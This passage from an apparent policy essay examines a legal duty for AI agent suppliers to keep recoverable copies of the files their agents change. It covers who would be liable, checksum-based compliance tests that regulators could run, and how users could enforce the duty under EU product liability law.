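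The most workable rule would probably make the application's supplier responsible for keeping the originals and let it use the operating system's tools to do so. The user would then have one company to complain to, usually the one whose name is on the product. The EU directive follows a similar pattern. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent counts as the manufacturer, and if a defective model caused the damage, the model's developer can be liable as well. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can also be liable. Lawmakers could also copy the directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software, so that volunteers don't have to meet a duty designed for large companies.

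### How to check compliance

A regulator wouldn't need to understand the model to test whether it keeps originals. A tester could fill a folder with files, record the checksum of each, and give the agent work that makes it edit some directly, change others through a script, and hand a few to a sub-agent. The tester would then restore everything and compare the checksums. If $n$ files changed and $m$ came back byte for byte, the recovery rate is

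$$\frac{m}{n}.$$

A product that is required to keep originals should score 1. Agents whose checkpoints miss changes made through the shell would fail at the second step.

Other tests follow from the ways in which saved copies fail:

- Fill the disk, and check that the agent stops when it can't save a copy.
- Tell the agent to delete the saved copies, and check that it can't.
- Move the clock forward past the retention period, and search the disk for copies that should have gone.
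- Ask for a permanent deletion, and look for the file in every store the application uses.

These tests need far fewer runs than proving that a model is careful, which could take millions. Ordinary software that copies a file before each edit behaves much more predictably than a model, so a few hundred well-chosen cases would reveal most of its faults. Testers would still have to repeat the tests after updates.

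The graded rule is harder to check, because a tester also has to decide whether each action is in the right class. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their classification rules, and all passed. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules put actions in the right classes. A regulator would need independent reviewers and would have to settle their disagreements before fining anyone.

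Without a duty to keep the originals, regulators have little to inspect. A company can still face action for misleading consumers if it advertises an undo button that doesn't work.

Users could also enforce a duty to keep originals. If EU law made saved copies a mandatory safety requirement for agents, someone who had lost private files would only have to show that the agent hadn't saved copies for the court to presume it was defective. There would also be much less to argue about over what the public is entitled to expect from an agent, which is the part of a claim that an ordinary user is least able to prove. The requirement would have to come from product safety law, because countries can't make the liability rules themselves stricter.
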